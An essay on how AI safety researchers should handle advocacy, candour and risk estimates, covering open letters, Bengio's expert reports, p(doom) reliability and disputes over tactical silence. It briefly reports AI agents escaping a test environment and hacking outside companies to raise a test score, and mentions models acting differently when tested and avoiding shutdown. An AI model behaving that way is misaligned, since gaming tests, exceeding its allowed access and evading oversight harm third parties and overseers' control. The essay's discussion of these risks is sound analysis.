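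Its two conditions leave scientists to judge whether developers can control a superintelligence and the public to decide whether it wants one, a division Weber might have liked. But the signatories didn't say who would judge whether scientists agree, or what exactly the ban would cover. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, argues in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that such details can come later. He compares laws against child pornography, where experts and legislators settled the definitions only after people broadly agreed on a ban. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those legislators could already point to clear cases, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. A ban imposed before one exists will probably turn into limits on computing power or research, and signatories who agree about superintelligence might disagree strongly about those limits.

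On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies responded with Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

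The open letter is also advocacy, since it asks one government to take one specific action, but the request is modest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as building the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. No company wants to slow down alone, and none would trust a rival's promise to do the same without a way to check. Employees who want an immediate halt and those who hope never to need one can both ask for a way to check. The signatories were trying to widen the choice of policies, which in Pielke's terms is closer to the role of an honest broker than that of an issue advocate. According to the AI blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

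CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened without the statement's "if", reporting that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. A researcher who signs a conditional statement should expect to see it reported the next day as an unconditional demand. She can't rely on the wording alone to keep her out of advocacy, though that isn't a reason to refuse to sign.

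### Bengio in two roles

Bengio had been a public advocate for eight months when governments asked him to chair an international report on AI safety, modelled on the IPCC. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explains that he became chair in November 2023, after a resolution by 30 countries at a summit in Britain. The interim report came out in May 2024, and he writes that "as requested, it does not make policy recommendations". Full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The 2026 report, which runs to 220 pages with contributions from 100 experts, also makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

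Bengio has since taken on a similar job at the United Nations. He and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chaired the first report of its scientific panel on AI, released on 1 July 2026. Mila, the research institute he founded, says the panel's mandate is "to advance scientific understanding of AI" and to ensure that the best available evidence informs international deliberations. Mila describes the lack of policy recommendations as "a choice meant to protect the Panel's ability to stay strictly evidence-based" and to avoid politicizing its work.

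Both bodies are closer to Pielke's science arbiters than to his honest brokers, because neither sets out the policies to choose from. Unlike his arbiters, though, they also give warnings. One of the UN panel's central findings is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel makes no recommendations, so this finding shows that an official committee can warn without recommending, a role missing from Pielke's scheme.

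There is a good case for the chair of an expert report to stay out of policy debates, as Susan Solomon did when she co-chaired an IPCC report. Whoever runs a large review has to decide which studies are solid enough to include and how prominent to make the frightening ones. Heather Douglas's argument about the rat livers, that such judgments involve values, applies to every one of these decisions, and a reader can't recheck them all in a 220-page report. The timing of a chair's advocacy can also look bad. In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim update to the safety report he chairs, and in the same month he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. An official from a government that dislikes the prohibition now has an easy excuse for ignoring the update.

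Audiences also struggle to keep the two roles apart. In the Transformer interview, Bengio said that AI is advancing much faster than the methods for managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Later, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he said that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement. The journalist carefully marked the change, but a day later many readers may not remember which remark he made in which role.

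On the other side, Bengio had signed the pause letter before the 30 countries adopted their resolution, so they knew his views. A chair who held the same opinions but kept them to himself would be worse, because his leanings would affect the drafting just as much and readers wouldn't know to look for them. Bengio also doesn't write the reports alone. The UN panel has 40 members from 37 countries who serve in a personal capacity, and the countries nominated 32 of the experts who worked on the interim safety report.

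The reports also offer some evidence that Bengio's advocacy did not bias them. If he had bent the interim report towards his cause, one would expect it to say that dangerous AI is coming soon. Instead, his own summary says that there is considerable uncertainty about the pace of progress, which could plateau at any moment or accelerate. The UN report identifies subjects on which the evidence is too uneven for firm conclusions, such as AI's effects on the economy. But both descriptions come from Bengio or his institute, and a sceptic would want a hostile reader to go through the drafts.

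Disclosure therefore fully answers the charge of stealth but only partly answers the charge of bias. Readers who know the chair's opinions can make some allowance for them, but they can't tell how much to make or where in the report it is needed. Other people with the power to object protect a report from a biased chair, and a panel could strengthen this protection by printing dissents or by pairing an alarmed chair with a sceptical one. A chair who campaigns openly does little damage when those checks are in place, and they are needed just as much when the chair stays silent.

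Whether he has a *duty* to campaign is a separate question. His reports already carry the warning with more authority than he would have alone, and plenty of other people can argue for a ban. If his advocacy makes some governments trust the reports less, he would be justified in leaving the campaigning to others.

### What a scientist's p(doom) is worth

A report with 100 contributors can leave out its chair's estimate of the odds of catastrophe, but interviewers ask individual researchers for theirs, and the answer usually becomes the headline.

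Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, think governments should give no weight to estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI existential catastrophe. They first argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. In September 2026, when p(doom) was widely in the news, they republished the essay there with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They object that people hear a percentage and assume a tested method produced it. They don't accuse anyone of trying to mislead, and they support forecasting in general; Narayanan advises a forecasting panel.

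They consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident because many similar drivers have had one, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. An astronomer can combine past cases with theory. She has data on thousands of small asteroid impacts, knows how frequency falls as size rises, and can calculate how big an asteroid would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

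That leaves personal judgement. The essay argues that a forecaster with a superb record on other questions, such as elections, could be wildly wrong about extinction without anyone being able to tell. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of everything, and another is identical except that he never gives a figure below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. But such events almost never happen, so his mistakes hardly affect his score. Showing reliably that he was worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

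Estimates of the risk vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median estimate among people with a proven record of forecasting was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters of extinction aren't drawing on "any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. They also suspect that the figures are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to enter the field, and because a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment.

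Waiting won't settle who is right about the risk. Suppose you think a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.4% are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in ten years, you should give the researcher about a 47% chance of being right and the sceptic 53%. Harford describes one attempt to get round this, in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths, that people can observe and learn from. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%.

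The claim about special knowledge is fair for the overall estimate but goes too far for some of its parts. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build systems able to outwit us within ten years, a 40% chance that such systems would escape control, and a 50% chance that an escape would end in extinction. Multiplying these gives a p(doom) of 10%. If her job is to test whether AI systems deceive their testers, she knows more than nearly anyone about the chance of escape. But she may know almost nothing about the chance that an escape would end in extinction, which depends on things like how hard it is to make a pathogen that kills everyone. If a biologist persuaded her that 5% was more realistic for that last step, her p(doom) would fall from 10% to 1% without any change in her own field.

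Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes this complaint more bluntly, saying that most of the alarmed insiders know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. A researcher can remedy this by presenting the parts of her argument separately and saying which ones she has studied. She would then claim authority only where she has it, and a biologist would know what to correct.

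A second reply came from a reader of the 2024 essay, who asked whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies raise it. Their partial answer, in a footnote, is that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. This is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the danger. The philosopher Carissa Véliz shares their doubts about the numbers. She said in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are guesses, coloured by what we want. But she also said that the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Those people could reasonably ask the companies for proof too.

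Not every policy depends on a precise estimate of p(doom). A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* commented that 2% and 17% would call for very similar responses. That is true of inspections and safety research, which cost little compared with either risk, but not of a ten-year halt, which a parent of a sick child might accept at one figure and reject at the other. So a rough estimate can support a demand for precautions much better than a demand for a ban.

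Estimates of the risk can also change with evidence, at least a little. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes what would change the minds of people on both sides by 2030. One of the strongest candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them more worried, and the worried group said that they would worry less if none appeared. A researcher who can produce such a demonstration has much better evidence to show the public than a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

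Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain how they arrived at their probabilities of catastrophe, not to keep them private. They strongly disagree with the extinction statement but praise it for being blunt without pretending to measure the risk. They also describe how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, was only 15%. But adjectives are worse than numbers, because "a serious risk" might mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another, and the speaker can never be shown to be wrong. If a researcher gives a number, openly calls it a guess and explains her reasons, people at least know what she thinks.

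### Which claims need defending

Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who predict disaster to give reasons. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, ask the same of the much larger number of machine-learning researchers who promise benefits. They call statements in research papers about what a method will do for people "social claims". One well-known paper said that a facial recognition model was closely approaching human-level performance. A facial recognition error later led to the false arrest of Robert Williams. Usually the only evidence for a social claim is a score on a standard test, and the researcher faces no consequences if the benefit never arrives. Meanwhile, the claim helps bring in money, later papers cite it, and journalists, regulators and the people affected have to learn the technical side before they can dispute it.

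Some researchers would object that their job is to build models and that they have no training in social questions. Kou and colleagues think this objection is mistaken. A simple answer is that nobody forced the researcher to make the claim, and she can leave it out if she isn't competent to defend it.

Their examples are promises, but a threat is also a social claim. A researcher who tells a funder that her work could cure cancer, and tells a newspaper that it could kill everyone, needs an argument for both claims. It would be strange to require a validated model for the warning but accept a hopeful paragraph in support of the promise. Most forecasts of AI's benefits would do no better than p(doom) on Narayanan and Kapoor's tests.

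Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, discusses a third kind of claim, that a system is safe. He starts from Merton's norms and argues that AI research needs stricter ones when it turns to safety. A model that gets 99.9% of answers right is excellent by the usual standard, but the other 0.1% could include a catastrophic failure. A model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Navaie wants stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe, as in aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He doesn't think AI researchers could calculate such a figure. His proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification, and a graded scheme for how much to disclose when full openness would be dangerous.

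As a first test, he examined ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none reported an independent check of its central claim. He scored the papers alone, and because there were only ten, he calculated that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who, like Merton, relies on rivals to keep scientists honest.

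Navaie seems to put the burden of proof on people who say that a system is safe, while the p(doom) essay seems to put it on people who want to restrict AI. Both can be right, because the burden depends on what a person proposes to do to others. A company that releases a system exposes people to its failures, so it owes them strong evidence that the system is safe. If a government bans the system, it takes something away from people and owes them strong evidence that the system is unsafe. A researcher who warns that the evidence of safety is weak does neither. She has to give reasons that others can examine, but she doesn't have to prove that disaster is coming. If she also campaigns for the ban, she takes on the government's burden as well.

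### Distraction and self-interest

Some critics think extinction warnings do harm, whether or not the reasoning behind them is sound, because they draw attention away from what AI is doing to people now. Others add that AI companies want this distraction.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives respond to threats of regulation by talking about future harm, whereas tobacco executives called for more research into present harm. In early 2023, while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives signed the pause letter, but none of them followed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement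 and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weaker rules. Companies in every industry lobby against regulation, usually by playing down dangers. Ignoring the pause letter is also poor evidence of bad faith, since a person can sincerely want everyone to stop and see no point in stopping alone. Musk, who announced a new AI company that July, is harder to defend. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but so did many academics with no AI company to protect.

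In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi also replies that if the companies wanted to spread fear of extinction, they wouldn't discourage their own staff from talking about it, and the most worried employees wouldn't keep resigning in order to speak. This counts against a planned campaign, but the companies could still gain from the warnings. A chief executive may enjoy giving a grand warning about the power of his product and still not want an employee to say that he is building it recklessly. A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true, even when the speaker has shares to sell.

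The objection that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch have both urged people to concentrate on known harms, such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument and find little evidence for it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risk. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. The researchers grant that there are some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so readers may want to check their findings. The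 evidence also doesn't establish how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of the objection in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They think the recent warnings are sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety. They worry that the focus on extinction draws attention away from other catastrophes. They take seriously the possibility that swarms of AI agents could bring down most of the internet, and they complain that security researchers barely study it. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the break-ins got a small fraction of the press coverage that Jacob Coxon's resignation and his talk of extinction got in September.

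But the order of events weakens the complaint. The break-ins had lost the public's attention weeks before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have displaced them, and if anything it revived interest in them. Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor as finding that voters' concern about AI rose as much in one week after the resignation as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Members of Congress who had shown little interest began crowding into meetings to ask what they should do.

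Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask whether louder warnings lead to better policy, but their own example suggests that quieter ones don't. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and said that most countries could prepare for a dollar or two per person a year. Governments mostly ignored the warning, even though it had the strong evidence and cost estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

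## 2023 to 2026: Whether AI safety researchers should say all they believe

Many people who advise governments about AI have deliberately kept their warnings mild. Schneider described climate scientists who were tempted to sound surer than they were so that people would listen. An AI researcher who thinks AI could well kill everyone is often tempted to understate her view instead, because a minister who hears it may take her for a crank. She talks to him about terrorists using chatbots and asks for a rule on safety reports. Hansen thought glaciologists understated their fears mainly out of professional caution. It is harder to excuse the AI researcher, who does so as a tactic.

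### Leahy and Gabe's accusation

In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe accused much of their own community of doing this. Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI company in London, and Gabe was his colleague Gabriel Alfour. They had talked to safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Too many of them, they wrote, reasoned like this:

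1. It would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that isn't feasible.
2. So I will advocate something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If I state an extreme belief or back an infeasible policy, people will take me less seriously on the feasible one.
4. So I will be tactical about what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Gabe replied that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the speaker intends and however it feels to her.

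Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop training more capable AI if its tests reveal dangers it can't yet protect against. Many safety researchers praised these policies in public. Leahy and Gabe thought many of them privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped, and that not stopping carried a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. Politicians heard only the praise. When Leahy and Gabe asked for a halt, people told them that most safety experts disagreed, much as the lawyer had challenged Hansen to name a glaciologist who agreed with him.

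They proposed a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters. They accepted that this would cost people influence in the short term, and said a person should be honest even if honesty seems to make disaster more likely. That sounds like Weber's ethic of conviction, but they also argued that a person who misleads officials hurts allies she has never met and makes it more acceptable for people around her to do the same.

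### What the accused believed

Leahy and Gabe said the loudest silence was that of Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, which had promoted scaling policies. Christiano answered in the comments that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically hard. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. ControlAI, a campaign group whose director also worked at Conjecture, had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, so that estimate was already public.

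Other people in the thread said they didn't hold the belief that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who put the overall chance of doom at about 35%, thought a pause in training larger models might achieve little if chips and algorithms kept improving, and that an effective pause would mean asking chip makers such as Nvidia to more or less shut down. He thought good scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%, partly by forcing a stop if one proved necessary. A researcher who holds this view and praises scaling policies is not hiding a wish for an immediate halt.

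Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected to the charge of bad faith. He argued that discussion becomes almost impossible once people treat someone's words as calculated moves instead of taking them at face value. Leahy and Gabe had said that anyone who wanted a halt could easily prove them wrong by writing that publicly. But someone who doesn't want a halt can't disprove the charge this way, because if he says so, he sounds exactly like someone who is hiding his belief. Leahy and Gabe also called the practice "lying for personal gain", and a commenter pointed out that few people would describe seeking influence to save everyone's life that way.

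These replies show that Leahy and Gabe accused too many people, and named at least one on weak evidence, but not that the practice was rare. Eli Tyre, who disliked the post's framing, agreed with almost all of its content. He had recently interviewed people in AI policy while assessing a grant, and thought many of them said only true things but left out the ones that would sound too extreme. For example, they would argue for regulation by saying that AI might help somebody build a biological weapon, and not mention that AI might take over.

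### Lying, misleading and not volunteering

Whether Tyre's policy advisers were dishonest depends on what their listeners could reasonably conclude. Suppose a minister invites a researcher to discuss a bill on safety reports. The researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% and thinks the bill would barely lower it.

If she tells him that the chance of extinction is negligible when she believes otherwise, she is lying. If he asks what worries her about AI and she mentions only terrorists making a virus, she is misleading him. Her answer is true, since terrorists do worry her, but he will conclude that she has told him her main fears. If he asks only how long a company would need to write a report and she answers just that question, she has merely not volunteered what she believes.

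A duty of honesty forbids misleading people as well as lying to them. A minister who relies on a researcher ends up with much the same false belief either way. A minister who has never heard of the danger doesn't know to ask about it, so a misleading remark can't be excused, as people sometimes excuse them, on the grounds that the listener could have asked another question.

Honesty doesn't require a researcher to volunteer everything she believes. One commenter took iron supplements once a week and never mentioned it in brief conversations, so people predictably believed that he didn't take them. By Leahy and Gabe's definition, he was lying to nearly everyone he met. The definition is too broad because it counts any silence that leaves a false belief in place. Silence misleads when the listener can reasonably infer something from it. People draw such inferences when a safety expert lists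 the dangers of AI and leaves one out, but not when a stranger doesn't mention his supplements.

The researcher who answered only the question about reports may still have done something wrong. If the minister is relying on the bill to keep the country safe, she may have a duty to warn him that it won't. But this duty, unlike the duty not to deceive him, can give way to other considerations.

Commenters in the thread also discussed a harder, real case from a US Senate hearing. A senator asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arrive. The first two played the risks down. The third, Jason Matheny, who heads the research institute RAND, said it was a really difficult question and that he didn't know. Some commenters assumed he privately took the danger seriously and thought his answer was misleading. Another thought he was answering the part about timing. None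 of them knew his private estimate, so they couldn't establish that he had misled anyone. But a witness who thinks the danger is credible should say that as well as "I don't know", particularly after two other witnesses have played it down.

A researcher who would prefer a halt can still honestly support scaling policies, as long as she doesn't suggest that they are enough. Another commenter observed that people in politics often ask for what seems feasible rather than what they ideally want. Most politicians know this, so they won't assume that a bill is everything its supporters hoped for.

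Three days after Christiano's reply to the accusation, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy did this in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He had spent months promoting scaling policies, but he wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He put the risk of AI with the wrong goals running the world at between 10% and 90% if companies built sufficiently advanced AI soon. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic.

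But Karnofsky wasn't sure that campaigning for a pause would do any good, because it might produce only a partial one. If some countries paused, researchers could move to others. If a government banned large training runs but not better algorithms or more chips, progress after the ban ended might be much faster than it would otherwise have been. Karnofsky published his views partly so that nobody would mistake his lack of campaigning for opposition. He thought someone should be campaigning for a pause, though he hadn't decided that he should.

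### Soares and the courage to be blunt

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks researchers are largely mistaken to fear that candour will ruin their chances of being heard. In June 2025 he argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should say what they believe about the danger, loudly and often, even if they work in policy. He thinks that if a speaker treats her fear of AI as embarrassing, her listeners will too.

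Soares describes encouraging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The most serious risk they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, which he thought could start within three years.

Most of Nate Soares's evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The title fairly summarizes the book's argument about superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky sent out advance copies and asked for endorsements.

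| Whom they approached | How they responded |
|---|---|
| Celebrities they had no connection to, such as Barack Obama | Few replied |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book in private |
| Seven national-security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People they could reach through a friend of a friend, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Almost all took the issue seriously, and most endorsed the book |

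Soares deserves credit for reporting the refusals, which most authors would leave out. But the people who knew most about AI and the people who would have to pass the laws mostly declined to speak publicly. His record of the other approaches is also incomplete, because the table he tried to keep "quickly devolved into chaos".

Seven is also a small sample. Even if Soares had picked the seven at random, strong praise from five of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. And people can praise a book without accepting its conclusion. Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, wrote only that the authors raise an incredibly serious issue that demands attention. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. He was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the book's proposals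 deserved serious consideration.

Soares also has no comparison to support his claim that bluntness works better than caution. Nobody sent the same seven people a cautious version of the book, which they might have praised too.

A commenter argued that the endorsements would be surprising even if Soares had picked out only the best ones, because authors with such a message usually can't find any like these. This seems right. Many researchers assumed that respectable people would dismiss anyone who talked openly about extinction. A handful of former White House officials praised this book in print, which is enough to refute that assumption but not to show that bluntness changes policy.

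Alfour's evidence from Britain has much the same strengths and limits. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year and that 112 had backed its campaign on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. Experts had told him that politicians wouldn't listen to such concerns. A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. He pointed out that 33 had recently signed a motion about the effect of chatbots on children, so collecting that many signatures against AI may not be hard. He also looked up five of the 35 at random and found only one who seemed to have spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour answered that he was showing the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, and he has a good case for that.

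In *The Spectre*, Alfour also complained about groups that raise awareness of AI without mentioning extinction. ControlAI had once campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Alfour posted, called that campaign misleading and suspected its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied this and said people could reasonably care a great deal about fake pornography. If Habryka was right, the campaign was an example of the practice Alfour had condemned in 2023.

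Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that substitutes like this also fail as tactics. Arguments about an issue the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly off, and listeners conclude that she is either confused or hiding something. The two issues also need different remedies, since a law against deepfakes does nothing to stop a company from building a superintelligence. And if she comes back a year later to say that everyone may die, the official will wonder why she didn't mention it before.

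### The argument over SB 1047

Soares had argued for candour earlier, when friends of his were helping to draft SB 1047, a California bill that, in his words, "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". He advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction and to include much stronger rules. They disagreed and did neither. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

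One of the friends concluded that the advice had been dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares thought the bill had been too timid. Senator Ted Cruz was arguing that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance was arguing that it would protect the big technology companies from competition. Soares concluded from this that politicians had seen the bill as ordinary interference in a new industry. He found that understandable, since people who really expected everyone to die would ask for much more than an annual report.

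Soares admits that the episode fits both views, because both predicted that this bill would fail. Testing them against each other would require a blunter or milder bill introduced in similar circumstances. As the endorsements came in, the same friend said that these went slightly against what the friend had expected Washington to accept, but still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, since something that works in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier.

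Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was more critical in the comments. He thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and so less likely to pass. He couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it, surely not the companies and investors who had lobbied against the mild version. He agreed that Washington had become more receptive, but thought this was almost entirely because AI had become more capable. He thought the advice to always tell everyone how the issue looks to you was obviously wrong as a general rule, though perhaps good for Soares.

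Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a bolder bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. He added that a bill asking for annual reports gives everyone the impression that annual reports would more or less solve the problem. Soares thus largely conceded Shlegeris's point about votes and changed the question to what the bill was for. Shlegeris thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, so he saw its defeat as a real loss, whereas for Soares its passage would have been a small gain that also sent a misleading message.

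A legislator can sincerely propose a small step, so honesty alone doesn't settle whether the bill should have been modest. The drafters would have misled people only if they had presented it as an adequate answer to the danger. They could have described the danger fully in public while keeping the bill modest, though Soares might reply that this would make the bill look absurd.

Other commenters asked which belief people were supposed to state bravely. One agreed with Soares that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their fears, but he didn't believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. He thought people should find the position they could state with confidence, which might only be that the threat is real and society should do much more about it. He also doubted that people should always share their concerns.

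Another commenter, who put the risk at about 25%, said he couldn't honestly declare "this should stop", because he could imagine many ways for a movement to stop AI to make things worse. He compared it to Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime had to go. They had a point about the Shah, but the outcome depended on how he lost power. If a norm of candour protects Yudkowsky's certainty but not this commenter's doubts about a halt, it becomes a demand that people endorse a policy.

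### Is political will the bottleneck?

Being candid takes little time, so a researcher can do it and continue her research. In July 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argued that many researchers should do more than be candid. Its author, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does the kind of advocacy he recommends. He discloses this near the top, calls it "either a conflict of interest or two years of data", and tells readers to discount his claims accordingly.

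Segerie argues that people already know many ways to reduce the risk but aren't using them. One safety group rates how well AI companies manage risk and gives the best company, Anthropic, 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of them would score 59%. He thinks the measures go unused because the people in charge don't believe in the problem. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, but only about three who push for safety even when they stand to lose something by it.

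Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A word search can miss people who express the same worry in other words. A reader who used an AI model to go through the submissions found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised loss of control or something like it. Segerie accepted the correction but pointed out that very few of the 108 mentioned extinction.

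Segerie says there are about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. He would like the numbers to be about equal, or even three advocates for each researcher. He thinks officials need to hear a warning several times from independent people, and cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. A shift that size would move someone in the middle of the range past about three people in a hundred. If persuasion is that slow, a visit to a ministry is still useful even from the tenth honest expert. The study's result also casts some doubt on Alfour's claim that persuasion is the easiest step once lawmakers have heard about the danger.

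Someone who agrees that the field needs more advocates might still have good reason to stay in research. Economists say that a person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others would by doing it. Suppose a researcher could produce four useful results in a year or persuade two officials, while her colleague could produce one result or persuade one official. The field needs to persuade one official. If the researcher does it, she spends half the year on it, and the two of them produce three results. If the colleague does it, they produce four. The colleague should therefore do the persuading, even though the researcher is better at it.

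But if persuading an official does as much good as three research results, her two officials are worth six results, and she should leave the laboratory. The same holds whenever an official is worth more than two results to her. Segerie in effect claims that officials are now worth a lot more than results for most people in the field. He may be right, but nobody has measured how many results an official is worth, and the number will fall as more people take up advocacy. To show how much political will could achieve, Segerie cited Greenblatt's estimate that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt told him that he now expected a smaller reduction, to around 19%.

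Advocates also depend on research, and would soon be short of evidence to show people if every experimenter became an advocate. In all his presentations to officials, Segerie shows the same experiment, in which AI models behaved dangerously. Alfour's critic found only one British MP speaking about superintelligence, and that MP relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models.

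Another reason for researchers to stay out of advocacy is to keep their access to institutions. Segerie grants that international institutions invite CeSIA partly because they see it as a serious technical organisation, and that they keep pure advocacy groups at a distance. He suggests that some people work inside these institutions while others press them from outside. This division is sensible as long as the insiders don't mislead anyone. If an official listens to a researcher only because he is mistaken about what she thinks, her access does little to help him understand the danger.

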